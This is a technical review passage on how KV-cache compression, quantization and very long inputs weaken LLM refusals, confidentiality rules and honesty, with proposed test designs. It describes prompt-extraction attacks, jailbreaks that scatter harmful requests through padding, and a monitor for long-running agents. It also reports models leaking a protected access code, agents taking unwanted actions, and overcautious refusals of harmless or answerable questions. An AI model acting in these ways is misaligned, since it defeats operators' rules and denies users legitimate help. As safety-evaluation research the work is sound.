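Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested five eviction policies on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B:

- StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens and the most recent ones.
- H2O keeps the tokens that received the most attention, on average, from the tokens after them.
- SnapKV keeps the last few tokens of the prompt and the earlier ones that they attend to most.
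- TOVA drops the tokens that receive the least attention from the very last token.
- K-Norm drops the tokens whose keys contain the largest numbers overall, because such keys tend to attract little attention.

The researchers compressed only the prompt, before the model began to answer. Operators have a good reason to compress a system prompt this way, since the same text precedes every user's question. The researchers did not test eviction during a long reply, which may cause similar problems.

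The first test used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as answering in a particular language. Under StreamingLLM, Llama got worse at following some types of instruction faster than others, and the decline began sooner when a prompt contained several instructions. For example, Llama almost always followed language instructions at low compression but soon began to ignore them as compression increased, a change that an average score across instruction types would hide. The effects also varied with the compression policy and the model, so a result for one combination does not reliably predict the result for another.

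### Losing one instruction and keeping another

The system prompt in the main experiment began with a confidentiality rule, which told the model not to disclose its instructions and to decline any question about them. A task instruction from IFEval followed. In one test the user asked the model to do the task, and in the other to repeat all its previous instructions. Chen, Geh and colleagues measured leakage by how much of the task instruction's wording reappeared in the reply.

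Under most policies, the models kept following the task instruction well even at high compression, but leakage rose sharply. They could still follow instructions in general, but they followed the user's request over a higher-ranking rule because little of that rule was left in the cache. An operator who checked only that the application still did its job would not have noticed the leakage.

Leakage fell again at the highest compression levels, although the model had not regained the rule against revealing its instructions. A model can leak an instruction only if it has lost that rule but still has the instruction. It has both when the cache drops few tokens, so it declines, and it has nothing left to repeat when the cache drops nearly all of them. Testers should therefore measure leakage at several compression levels, since a test at only the highest level could miss leakage at intermediate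 ones.

The keep rate is the share of an instruction's tokens that remain in the cache. Suppose a 100-token rule comes before a 100-token task and the operator halves the cache. StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens and the last 96, which leaves 4% of the rule and 96% of the task. H2O and SnapKV also favor later instructions, H2O because tokens tend to attend to their neighbors and SnapKV because the last few tokens belong to the later instruction. Chen, Geh and colleagues call this imbalance eviction bias. It was especially strong in StreamingLLM and SnapKV, the policies most likely to leak the prompt.

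When the researchers put the task first and the rule after it, the models quickly became worse at the task instead. The results did not reverse exactly, since TOVA tended to keep more of the confidentiality rule in either order, perhaps because the rule's commanding wording attracts attention. K-Norm came closest to treating both instructions equally, but models using it still leaked the prompt and followed the task poorly, because it kept the wrong tokens from each. A tester can calculate keep rates without generating any replies, so they are a quick warning sign, but balanced rates don't prove that the rules still work.

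Testers need to run the same leakage test on the uncompressed model. With system prompts of 3,000 to 4,000 words, the confidentiality rule failed even when the cache was complete, so leakage at higher compression did not indicate whether eviction had any effect.

### Protecting instructions from eviction

Fair eviction gives every instruction the same keep rate. If instructions X and Y have n_X and n_Y tokens, the policy keeps b_X and b_Y of them so that

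b_X / n_X = b_Y / n_Y

In the example above, StreamingLLM would keep the first four tokens, 47 more from the rule and 49 from the task. Alternatively, the operator can list tokens that the policy must never evict. Chen, Geh and colleagues protected the words that forbid disclosure and the sentence the model should use to decline.

They scored each change as half the gain in task accuracy plus half the reduction in leakage, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives averages for compression levels from 40% to 70%, first for Llama 3 and then for Qwen2.5:

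| Policy | Protected tokens | Fair eviction |
|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 0.196 / 0.169 | 0.220 / 0.183 |
| SnapKV | 0.051 / 0.124 | 0.047 / 0.048 |
| TOVA | 0.028 / 0.070 | 0.025 / 0.016 |
| H2O | 0.020 / 0.114 | 0.006 / 0.020 |
| K-Norm | 0.001 / 0.082 | 0.024 / 0.014 |

A score of 0.220 means the two changes add up to 0.44. Task accuracy declined slightly, so nearly all the benefit came from lower leakage. Some of the smaller gains, such as H2O's 0.006, are within their margins of uncertainty.

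Neither method noticeably slowed the model's replies. Above 70% compression, however, the protected tokens no longer fit in the cache. Fair eviction requires software that can identify where each instruction begins and ends. It also treats all instructions as equally important, although a safety rule may deserve a larger share of the cache.

If the system prompt is short, an operator can exempt all of it from eviction. At the 327,680 bytes per token calculated earlier for Llama-3-70B, a 500-token prompt takes up 0.16 GB, compared with 42 GB for a 128,000-token conversation.

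### Refusals after eviction

Trained refusals seem to survive eviction better than written rules do. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B on 200 prompts, each with safety instructions, then 2,048 tokens of harmless filler, then a harmful request. They kept only the first four tokens and the last 30% of the cache, which removed nearly all of the safety instructions but left the request intact.

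The refusal rate fell from 98.0% to 80.5% when measured by keyword search, but went from 99.0% to 99.5% when measured by a trained classifier. A human annotator read 56 replies on which the two methods disagreed and agreed with the classifier on 53. The model was still refusing but had stopped using the stock phrases, so a keyword monitor would have raised a false alarm.

The gap was even wider in a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B, where the keyword rate fell from 96% to 39% while the classifier's rate stayed at 100%. The two methods disagree on about 120 replies, more than the annotator read in the whole study, and some of these may be gibberish rather than refusals.

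The new wording also appeared when the researchers left the safety instructions out from the start, so losing those instructions doesn't explain it. It did not appear under SnapKV or in prompts without filler.

However, eviction lowered Qwen's refusal rate, as measured by the classifier, from 97.0% to 92.5% on 200 prompts from the official HarmBench set (p = 0.035). These tests also placed the request at the end of the prompt, where the policy was certain to keep it. In a jailbreak prompt, a policy based on attention might keep the distracting story and drop the words that make the request recognizably harmful.

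Ni and Lao (2026) propose this explanation in *AnchorKV*, after finding that jailbreaks against Llama-3.1-8B succeeded more often with a compressed cache, and more than twice as often in one test. Their repair makes the cache less likely to keep tokens that resemble harmful requests, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that losing such tokens causes compliance. Applying the repair too strongly made behavior worse. *Semantic Integrity Matters* (2025) also reports that aggressive compression can hurt safety scores disproportionately, and suggests that the cache loses important phrases from the system prompt. A tester should therefore include jailbreaks and vary where the harmful request appears.

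### Refusals with a rounded cache

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, left the weights at 16 bits and rounded only the cache. They tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. Their conference paper, *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, has the same number of models and headline figures. It describes the same project and is not a replication.

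This table shows the percentage of 520 AdvBench requests that six of the models refused:

| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8 | 94.2 | 91.9 | 47.7 | 14.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1 | 92.9 | 94.4 | 96.3 | 40.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1 | 63.3 | 61.9 | 63.5 | 17.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0 | 99.0 | 10.0 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
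| Qwen2.5-72B | 98.8 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 1.5 |

Xu and colleagues mainly report the share of a model's original refusals that turned into compliance. At 3 bits, DeepSeek-7B lost 51.6% of its refusals and Gemma-2-9B lost only 0.8%, but at 2 bits Gemma lost 91.8%. Testing only down to 3 bits would not have revealed how close Gemma was to collapse. Even the 72-billion-weight Qwen refused almost nothing at 2 bits, so size offered no protection at that level.

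This measure counts only losses, so it can make changes in both directions look like a large net loss. The researchers' headline example is Mistral-7B, which lost 50 of its 328 refusals (15.2%) at 4 bits while its perplexity rose by only 3%. But its total number of refusals fell by only six, so about 44 other requests must have gone from compliance to refusal. McNemar's test gives z = (50 − 44) / √94 = 0.62, which is no evidence of a net loss. The changes were real, though, since about 94 outcomes changed at 4 bits and only about 19 at 8 bits.

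The example therefore doesn't show that refusals can collapse without a rise in perplexity. In the AdvBench results, perplexity rose by at least a quarter whenever refusals had a net fall of more than 10 points, and DeepSeek's perplexity rose ninefold at 3 bits. But Llama's rose almost fivefold at 3 bits while it refused slightly more often. A large rise in perplexity was a sign of serious damage, but it didn't indicate which behavior would suffer.

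Damaged models also refused more harmless requests. At 3 bits, DeepSeek refused 58.0% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 17.2%, while its refusal rate on the unsafe ones fell from 93.0% to somewhere between 64% and 72%. Its separation (d′), calculated with the formula given earlier, dropped from 2.4 to less than 0.4, which means it barely distinguished safe prompts from unsafe ones.

At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B refused 97.2% of safe XSTest prompts but only 10.0% of harmful AdvBench requests. Its perplexity had risen from 6.5 to about 45,000, so the classifier may have been labeling broken text. A tester has to read the replies when a model is this badly damaged, though here a small human check found almost the same loss of refusals as the classifier did.

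Even an 8-bit cache may not be a safe null build. Xu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B in vLLM on 100 AdvBench requests. The model refused 99% of them with a 16-bit cache, 93% with the 8-bit format e4m3, and 69% with e5m2, another 8-bit format. Both 8-bit formats use some of their bits to cover a wide range of number sizes, which leaves e5m2 only two bits for precision. The 8-bit cache in the table used evenly spaced rounding and caused no loss.

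### Outlier channels and the per-channel repair

A channel is one position in a key or value list. A few outlier channels vary much more than the rest, and they cause the same problem as the weight of 7.0 in the earlier rounding example. Suppose an outlier channel covers a range of 16 and a channel that helps trigger refusal covers a range of 1. Four bits give 16 levels, separated by 15 steps. If the two channels share a step size, each step is about 1.07, which is wider than the refusal channel's entire range, so nearly all of that channel's information is lost. With its own step size of about 0.067, the refusal channel keeps 16 distinct levels.

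If R is the largest range and R_c the range of each refusal channel, Xu and colleagues show that separate steps reduce the squared rounding error in the refusal channels by the fraction

1 − (average of R_c²) / R²

In the example, this fraction is 1 − 1/256, or 99.6%. If the refusal channels are themselves the outliers, the fraction is close to zero, because the shared step is already the right size for them. The repair therefore works best when the refusal channels are not outliers.

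To find out which case applies, the researchers rounded one layer at a time and picked the layer where rounding reduced refusals the most. They then compared using a single rounding step for that whole layer with using a separate step for each channel. Separate steps eliminated Gemma's 5.4% loss and cut DeepSeek's from 33.3% to about 4%, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell only from 68.8% to about 31%.

A version that uses less memory gives each group of 64 channels its own step and adds about 3% to the cache. It reduced DeepSeek's loss at 3 bits from 51.6% to 7.6%, and Gemma's at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.7%. Qwen's loss at 4 bits barely fell, from 90.3% to 88.2%. Keeping Qwen's first two layers at 16 bits cut the loss to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory.

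The theory explains Gemma's repair better than Qwen's collapse. If Qwen's refusal channels partly overlap with its outliers, a shared step should have preserved them fairly well, yet Qwen failed at a higher precision than any other model. The diagnostic score isn't enough to choose a repair. Yi-1.5-9B scored about the same as Qwen, but the 64-channel groups worked well for Yi. The procedure takes about 35 minutes on one graphics card, which is fast enough for choosing a repair to try, but the repaired cache still needs the full set of tests.

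Keys deserve priority when memory is limited. In eight of nine models, rounding the keys alone caused at least 76% of the damage.

### Different failures need different tests

Eviction can remove one instruction while the rest of the application works normally. Tests of eviction should therefore include a separate prompt for every rule the operator relies on, in long contexts and at several compression levels. Coarse rounding affects every token, and refusal can collapse when the cache's precision drops by a single bit, so it makes sense to test one bit below the planned setting. Context length mattered less for rounding, as adding 512 to 8,192 tokens of filler did not consistently increase the loss of refusals in the two models Xu and colleagues tested.

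Ai, He and Guo (2026), in *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, compared the two methods directly, though on reasoning rather than refusal. They let Qwen3-8B write out its reasoning with a full cache, compressed the part of the cache that held the reasoning, and then had the model answer. Eviction left 256 tokens of it, while a quantization method called KIVI kept every token at 2 bits. In a separate test they inserted a false answer into the reasoning and counted how often the model adopted it. The table gives percentages:

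| Task and cache | Correct answers | Correct answers with flawed reasoning | False answer adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, full | 67.4 | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| Math, KIVI | 67.4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Math, SnapKV | 50.0 | 65.5 | 2.2 |
| Science, full | 57.7 | 42.3 | 1.6 |
| Science, KIVI | 58.8 | 55.5 | 4.3 |
| Science, SnapKV | 56.7 | 76.9 | 10.3 |

SnapKV hardly changed accuracy on the science questions, but the model adopted the false answer six times as often. Ai and colleagues conclude that keeping all the tokens matters more than storing them precisely. However, KIVI also increased flawed reasoning on the science questions.

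A limit of 256 tokens is severe for reasoning that can run to thousands of tokens, and larger limits restored much of the performance. When the researchers compressed the cache while the model was reasoning, SnapKV's accuracy on the 2026 math problems fell from 56.7% to 26.7%, and none of its correct answers had flawed reasoning. An accuracy test would have detected the damage in this more realistic setting.

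KIVI's good results on reasoning don't extend to refusal. Xu and colleagues found that with KIVI at 2 bits, Qwen2.5-7B lost 62% of its refusals and DeepSeek-7B lost 66%. Those are different models from Qwen3-8B, but an operator can't assume that a cache that preserves math performance also preserves refusals.

### The missing tests of honesty

None of these studies measured whether a compressed cache makes a model less truthful, less willing to admit ignorance, or more likely to give way to a user's false claim. Ai and colleagues came closest, but the false answers in their study appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a user's objection. A tester therefore has to run the honesty tests with the cache compressed.

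Eviction complicates the sycophancy test in particular. Suppose a model answers correctly from a document, the cache then drops the relevant passage, and the user objects. If the model changes its answer, it may be deferring to the user or may no longer have the evidence. Repeating the question without an objection helps distinguish these causes, because a model that has lost the passage will often answer incorrectly then too.

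## Testing a full context window

A long input can change a model's behavior even when the server keeps the entire cache at full precision. To test this, researchers usually take a task that the model handles well and add padding, which is extra text that doesn't change the task. They send everything in a single request, so a long history of exchanges can't be the cause of any change in behavior.

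### Harmful tasks with up to 800,000 tokens of padding

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, padded tasks from AgentHarm, the benchmark of malicious multi-step tasks for agents. They chose its easiest version, which gives step-by-step instructions and names the first tool to use, so that poor planning would not hide the effect of length. The padding ran to 200,000 tokens, or 800,000 for GPT-4.1-nano, and came in four kinds:

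- random tokens
- fiction unrelated to the task
- encyclopedia and textbook passages on related topics
- other AgentHarm tasks, which the prompt said to ignore

The researchers placed it either before or after the task. These are the main results, with random tokens after the task:

| Model | Context window | Refusal of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to nearly 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
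| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% to 10% or 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest test |

The two figures for Grok 4 Fast differ because the paper is inconsistent. In the abstract, the model's refusal rate is about 10% with 200,000 tokens of padding, but in the results section it fell to half of the original 80%. The text gives no exact counts, so the safest reading is that refusals fell by at least half. The paper is also inconsistent about when GPT-4.1-nano's refusals began to rise, giving 10,000 tokens in one place and 50,000 in another. GPT-4.1-nano refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, although its performance had continued to decline.

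Padding made both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast much worse at tasks of any kind. GPT-4.1-nano also refused more often and Grok less often, so refusal rates alone would suggest that the first became safer and the second more dangerous. But Grok's scores on harmful and harmless tasks both collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, so refusing less often did not lead it to complete more harmful tasks.

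Both models declined more slowly when the padding came before the task, which left the instructions close to where the model started work. GPT-4.1-nano scored best when the padding was fiction and worst when it was other tasks. The companies serving the models can add their own safety filters, which may explain some of these differences.

### Confused refusals and late refusals

A model that loses track of its task may refuse because it fails to identify what the task requires. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. Testing harmless versions of the same tasks helps reveal such refusals. Suppose a model refuses 5% of harmful tasks and 1% of harmless ones without padding, and 40% of harmful tasks and 35% of harmless ones with it. The model now refuses far more harmful tasks, but its separation (d′) has dropped from 0.68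 to 0.13, so its refusals barely distinguish harmful tasks from harmless ones.

Testers can also sort refusals by the reason given. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it calls the request harmful or gives no reason, but not if it only cites a lack of ability. AgentHarm's standard judge prompt, reproduced in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), also excludes replies that give technical problems as the reason. Both methods still count a bare "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that," which a confused model might also produce, so testers still need the harmless tasks.

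The timing of a refusal matters as well. AgentHarm's scorer marks a whole run as refused if any message in it is a refusal. An agent that sends the first of fifty fraudulent emails and then declines to continue gets the same mark as one that declines at once, even though the sent email can't be recalled. Late refusals were a small share of the total in Hadeliya and colleagues' tests, but that share grew with context length, especially for Grok 4 Fast.

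*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses a stricter judge prompt that requires an agent to refuse a harmful task immediately. That suits tasks that are plainly harmful from the start, but if the harm only becomes clear from a tool's output, a late refusal is the best possible outcome. Testers should therefore record which actions the agent completed before it refused.

### Harmful objectives that the model has to infer

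In AgentHarm the task states what the user wants. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested 15 models on objectives that no single passage stated. They split 100 AdvBench requests into incomplete fragments, scattered the fragments through the text of old books, and asked in neutral words for the complete procedure. For comparison, they also inserted each request whole. The table shows the average percentage of responses that they counted as safe:

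| Form of the request | No padding | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | 100 | 96 | 95 |
| Two fragments to combine | 60 | 46 | 45 |
| Three fragments that depend on each other | 54 | 43 | 41 |
| Four fragments with a missing link to deduce | 52 | 40 | 40 |

Splitting the request caused a drop of about 44 points before the researchers added any padding. Padding the split request caused a further drop of 14 points, nearly all of it by 16,000 tokens. When the request was stated in full, padding caused a drop of only about 5 points. A test that pads only requests stated in full would therefore miss most of the drop.

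The effect of padding varied widely by model. When the request was split into two fragments, GPT-oss-120b's rate of safe responses fell from 91% to 44% as the padding grew, Claude Haiku 4.5's barely changed (81% to 79%), and Qwen3-Next's rose from 57% to 69%. Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from 100% to 55% even when the request was stated in full. Results also depended on the set of requests. With fragments in 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b was safe 68% to 71% of the time on HarmBench and 37% to 44% on AdvBench.

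Fu and colleagues counted a response as unsafe only if the judge gave it the top score of 5, for completely fulfilling the request. These figures are therefore not refusal rates, because a response with some prohibited content or a failed attempt to help could count as safe. Qwen3-Next's apparent improvement may mean only that it combined the fragments less often.

To test whether models could combine the fragments, the researchers split harmless objectives in the same way. GPT-oss-20b reconstructed 95% to 100% of these at every context length. With four fragments in 64,000 tokens, it reconstructed every harmless objective, but only 40% of its responses to the harmful versions were safe, so difficulty finding the fragments can't explain the failures.

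That leaves two explanations for an unsafe response. The model may not have noticed that the objective was harmful, or it may have noticed and helped anyway. Fu and colleagues looked for the difference in GPT-oss-20b's written reasoning on 900 cases with 16,000 tokens of context:

| Reasoning effort | Safe | Did not recognize the harm | Recognized the harm but complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
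| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

In most failures at low effort, the model did not notice the harm. At medium and high effort, it had recognized the harm in more than 40% of its remaining failures. These proportions are approximate because written reasoning may leave out part of what led to an answer. Extra reasoning mainly helped the model notice harm. At 64,000 tokens, it raised the larger GPT-oss-120b's share of safe responses from 12% to 63%.

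### Invented facts and unanswered questions

Evidence on honesty in long inputs points in two directions. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models on generated documents. Some questions asked about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, or about details that a document left out, so any specific answer was a fabrication. Roig, who works for the company Kamiwaza AI, reports each model's lowest fabrication rate across four temperatures:

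| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3 4B (2507 version) | 25.3% | 29.8% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.8% | 22.1% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3 235B, 8-bit | 23.3% | 21.8% | 32.9% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 32.2% | not tested |

None of the 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens stayed below 10%. GLM 4.7 did better at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000 but failed badly at 200,000, so a tester who stopped at 128,000 would have had no warning. An earlier study with the same method, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), also found that GLM 4.6's rate jumped from 10.2% to 78.6%. But it measured a 40.9% rate for Qwen3 Next at 32,000 tokens, nearly six times Roig's later figure, so results from one set of questions may not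 carry over to another.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, read up to 512,000 tokens about a fictional universe. When asked about details that the text never gave, the models invented none in 5,760 responses. Eliav also tested sycophancy by stating a false figure and asking the model to confirm it. Models agreed at most 8.3% of the time in any condition.

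Instead of inventing figures, the models declined to answer more often as the context grew. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none of the false-figure questions at 2,000 tokens and 89.6% at 128,000. Sonnet 5 declined 15.4% at 2,000 tokens and 78.8% at 512,000. The correct figure was in the text every time, so declining was a mistake, much like refusing a harmless request. It also makes the absence of fabrication weaker evidence of honesty, because a model that declines nearly every question has few chances to invent an answer. Roig and Eliav tested different models and used different questions, and either difference could explain why their results disagree.

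Instructions against guessing can make a model miss facts that are in its context. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, filled four models' context windows with a condensed version of Balzac's novels and added invented facts. Telling ChatGPT-5-mini to admit when the answer wasn't in the text raised its score for avoiding fabrication from 73% to 90%, but lowered its accuracy on facts in the text from 89% to 72%. The other three models changed by no more than 3 points on either measure. Honesty tests therefore need both answerable and unanswerable questions at every length.

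These studies did not check citations. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) did not vary length, but it found that when a search returned only irrelevant passages, 65% of the agents' invented answers copied words from one of them. A citation checker that only confirms that the quoted words appear in the source would pass such an answer, so it also has to check that the passage supports the claim.

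### Instructions far from the reply

A system prompt normally comes first, so a long input puts more text between the operator's rules and the model's reply. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) tested the effect of this distance by inserting unrelated exchanges between a system instruction and a user's conflicting request. In one test, the system prompt told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English and the user asked for French. The model obeyed the system prompt 61.7% of the time after one inserted exchange and never after eight. Yet it was almost always right when asked directly whether the two instructions conflicted.

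On formatting rules, Gemma and Qwen3.6-35B increasingly failed because their reasoning left out the system instruction. But Gemma kept obeying safety rules at every distance, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes reasoned correctly about the conflict and then broke the safety rule. In one example, a model noted that it must not reveal an access code, then included the code in a summary of its instructions. Having the model check for conflicts or review its draft helped, and the better method cut formatting violations by 81% to 99%. Because the padding consisted of chat turns, these tests can't fully separate the effect of a longer context from the effect of more turns.

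*Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that the total amount of text limits how well a model follows its rules when it starts an answer, and that compliance then falls as the answer gets longer. One possible reason for the decline is that the distance from the rules at the top of the prompt grows as the model writes.

Moving an instruction has no consistent effect. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), compliance with the same instructions ranged from 26% when they were in a tool's description to 65% when the prompt repeated them. But an instruction's content explained four times as much of the variation as its location. Eliav moved a list of 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message, which helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to the fifth. Repeating an important rule near the end of the input is worth trying, but the operator should keep the original in the system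 prompt because a rule that appears only in the user's message may lose its higher priority.

### Long inputs to quantized models

Quantization that does little damage on short inputs can do much more on long ones. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) compared five Llama and Qwen models with quantized copies. On Ruler, a test of finding facts in long texts, every format performed about as well as the original at 8,000 tokens. The 8-bit copies also held up at 128,000 tokens, but the 4-bit copies got worse as the input grew, with average losses of up to 23%.

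The losses varied widely between models. In NF4, a 4-bit format that popular software uses by default, Llama-3.1-70B lost 59 points on OneRuler, a similar test in 26 languages, while Qwen2.5-72B gained 0.6. OneRuler includes questions with no answer in the text but combines them with the others, so the drop doesn't show whether Llama became worse at finding facts or at recognizing that they were missing.

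Roig's results also indicate that 8-bit weights add little risk. The 8-bit Qwen3 235B fabricated slightly more than the original at 32,000 tokens and slightly less at 128,000 and 200,000. Rounding the cache is riskier. *D-Quant* (2026) found that most low-bit cache methods lose accuracy rapidly as inputs grow. Some newer designs replace most of the cache with a fixed-size running state. *ReplaySSM* (2026) reports that rounding this state caused losses with long outputs but not with long inputs, so tests of those models need long outputs as well.

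None of this work measured refusals. An operator who serves a 4-bit model with long inputs has to test how the combination affects them.

### A test that separates length, content and position

Adding padding after a task makes the input longer, reduces the task's share of it, and puts the task farther from the reply. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested the effects of length and share separately on 15 safety classifiers, which are models that screen text for harmful content. When harmless text surrounded a harmful passage, detection fell from 76.0% at 256 words to 25.1% at 32,768. When copies of the harmful passage filled the whole input, detection fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%. Length alone therefore accounts for about a third of the drop in the first test, and the harmful passage's shrinking share accounts for most of the rest.

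The same dilution could mislead a judge model, so testers should show it only the original request and the reply. Chen and colleagues found that screening a long input in pieces improved detection, but an operator who does this could miss an objective split across pieces.

A practical design starts from one reference condition, such as 100,000 tokens of ordinary documents followed by the task, and changes one thing at a time:

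- **Length:** no padding, 10,000 tokens, 50,000 tokens, and the longest input the service accepts.
- **Content:** random tokens, documents on the task's own topic, and unrelated tasks, all at 100,000 tokens.
- **Position:** the task at the start and in the middle, with the same 100,000 tokens of padding.

This makes ten conditions, including the reference. With 400 prompts, the test needs 4,000 runs. Testing every combination of four padded lengths, four kinds of content and three positions, plus the runs without padding, would take 19,600. If one change causes a large shift, the tester can try it at other lengths. In a separate set of runs, the tester should move the operator's rule and keep the task in place.

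Testers should use the same prompts in every condition. Eliav found that Gemini's accuracy on one format seemed to rise from 90% to 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, but the questions had also changed. With a fixed set of 20 questions, accuracy did not improve. Testers should also vary the padding passages. They should count tokens with the model's own tokenizer, because the models Eliav tested used 1.1 to 1.6 times as many tokens as a standard estimate.

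The prompts should cover the same behaviors as a test of a quantized model, plus scattered objectives, both harmful and harmless. For agent tasks, the scores should distinguish immediate refusals, late refusals, claims of inability, incoherent replies and completed tasks.

To test quantization and length together, the tester runs the original and quantized builds with and without padding. Suppose refusal starts at 95% and drops to 92% with quantization alone, 90% with padding alone and 75% with both. The separate losses add up to 8 points but the combined loss is 20, so the interaction accounts for 12. Detecting an interaction takes about twice as many prompts as detecting a single shift of the same size, if the changes in the two comparisons are unrelated. At 15% churn, detecting a 5-point interaction takes roughly 940 prompts, each run under all four conditions.

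## Testing very long conversations and agent runs

A long conversation strains a model in ways a long document does not. The user can repeat a demand the model has already declined. The model's earlier replies stay in the context as precedents, so one lapse can lead to another. Messages that look harmless one at a time can add up to a serious risk. Once the context window fills, compaction may replace the operator's rules with a summary that leaves them out.

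The padding experiments described earlier tested length with few of these complications. Tests of long conversations have to tell the causes apart because the remedies differ. For example, training a model to resist pressure won't restore a rule lost when the conversation was summarized.

### OpenAI's evidence from ChatGPT and long-running agents

OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a crisis hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an unsafe answer many messages later. OpenAI published no failure rates and did not say how long a conversation had to be before this happened.

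Nine months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described new training to help the model recognize warning signs that emerge gradually. In tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. The tests were deliberately difficult, and OpenAI did not give the starting rates. If the 50% is a relative gain, the share of safe responses could have risen from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also gave no results for short conversations, so it is unclear how much of the gap between short and long conversations remains.

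The company also described safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier chats, meant to address risks that span separate conversations. For example, someone might talk about hurting a coworker in one chat and ask a seemingly ordinary question about that person's routine in the next. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm.

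The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. A factual error in a summary could make ChatGPT respond too cautiously to an innocent user. In everyday chats, however, OpenAI found no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a model trained to work alone for long periods took unwanted actions that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor before restoring limited access. The monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions so far, because steps that look acceptable one at a time can lead to an outcome the user would not approve. It can pause the session and alert the user.

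OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that a model trained to remember them better stayed aligned for longer. This suggests that some of the misbehavior began when models forgot their instructions, although OpenAI gave no figures.

### Conflicts repeated over several turns

*Hierarchical Alignment* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B follow a system prompt's formatting rules when the user contradicts them. When the user didn't contradict the rules, the models followed them 82% to 90% of the time in multi-turn tests. When the user contradicted the rules in both turns of a two-turn conversation, accuracy fell below 15% for most of the baselines, including versions told to reason step by step. The models recovered more often when the user contradicted the rules only in the first turn. A more forceful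 system prompt helped them recover but was not enough when the user contradicted the rules in both turns. Because these conversations had only two turns, the result reflects repeated contradiction rather than conversation length.

Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *IHDec*, used the same benchmark, IHEval. They included a version of Llama trained with ISE, a method that marks each piece of text with the role it came from so that the model can learn which role ranks higher. The table shows the percentage of conflicts in which each model followed the system prompt:

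| Model | Single turn | Multiple turns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.1 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with ISE | 26.8 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.3 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.7 | 25.8 |

A single-turn test would have favored the ISE version of Llama, which did much worse than the ordinary version over multiple turns. Ordinary Llama did better with more turns, as Yang and colleagues also found. One likely reason is that in some multi-turn tests the user contradicts the rule only once, which gives the model a chance to recover. In a separate test of Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights, accuracy stayed between 12% and 13% regardless of size.

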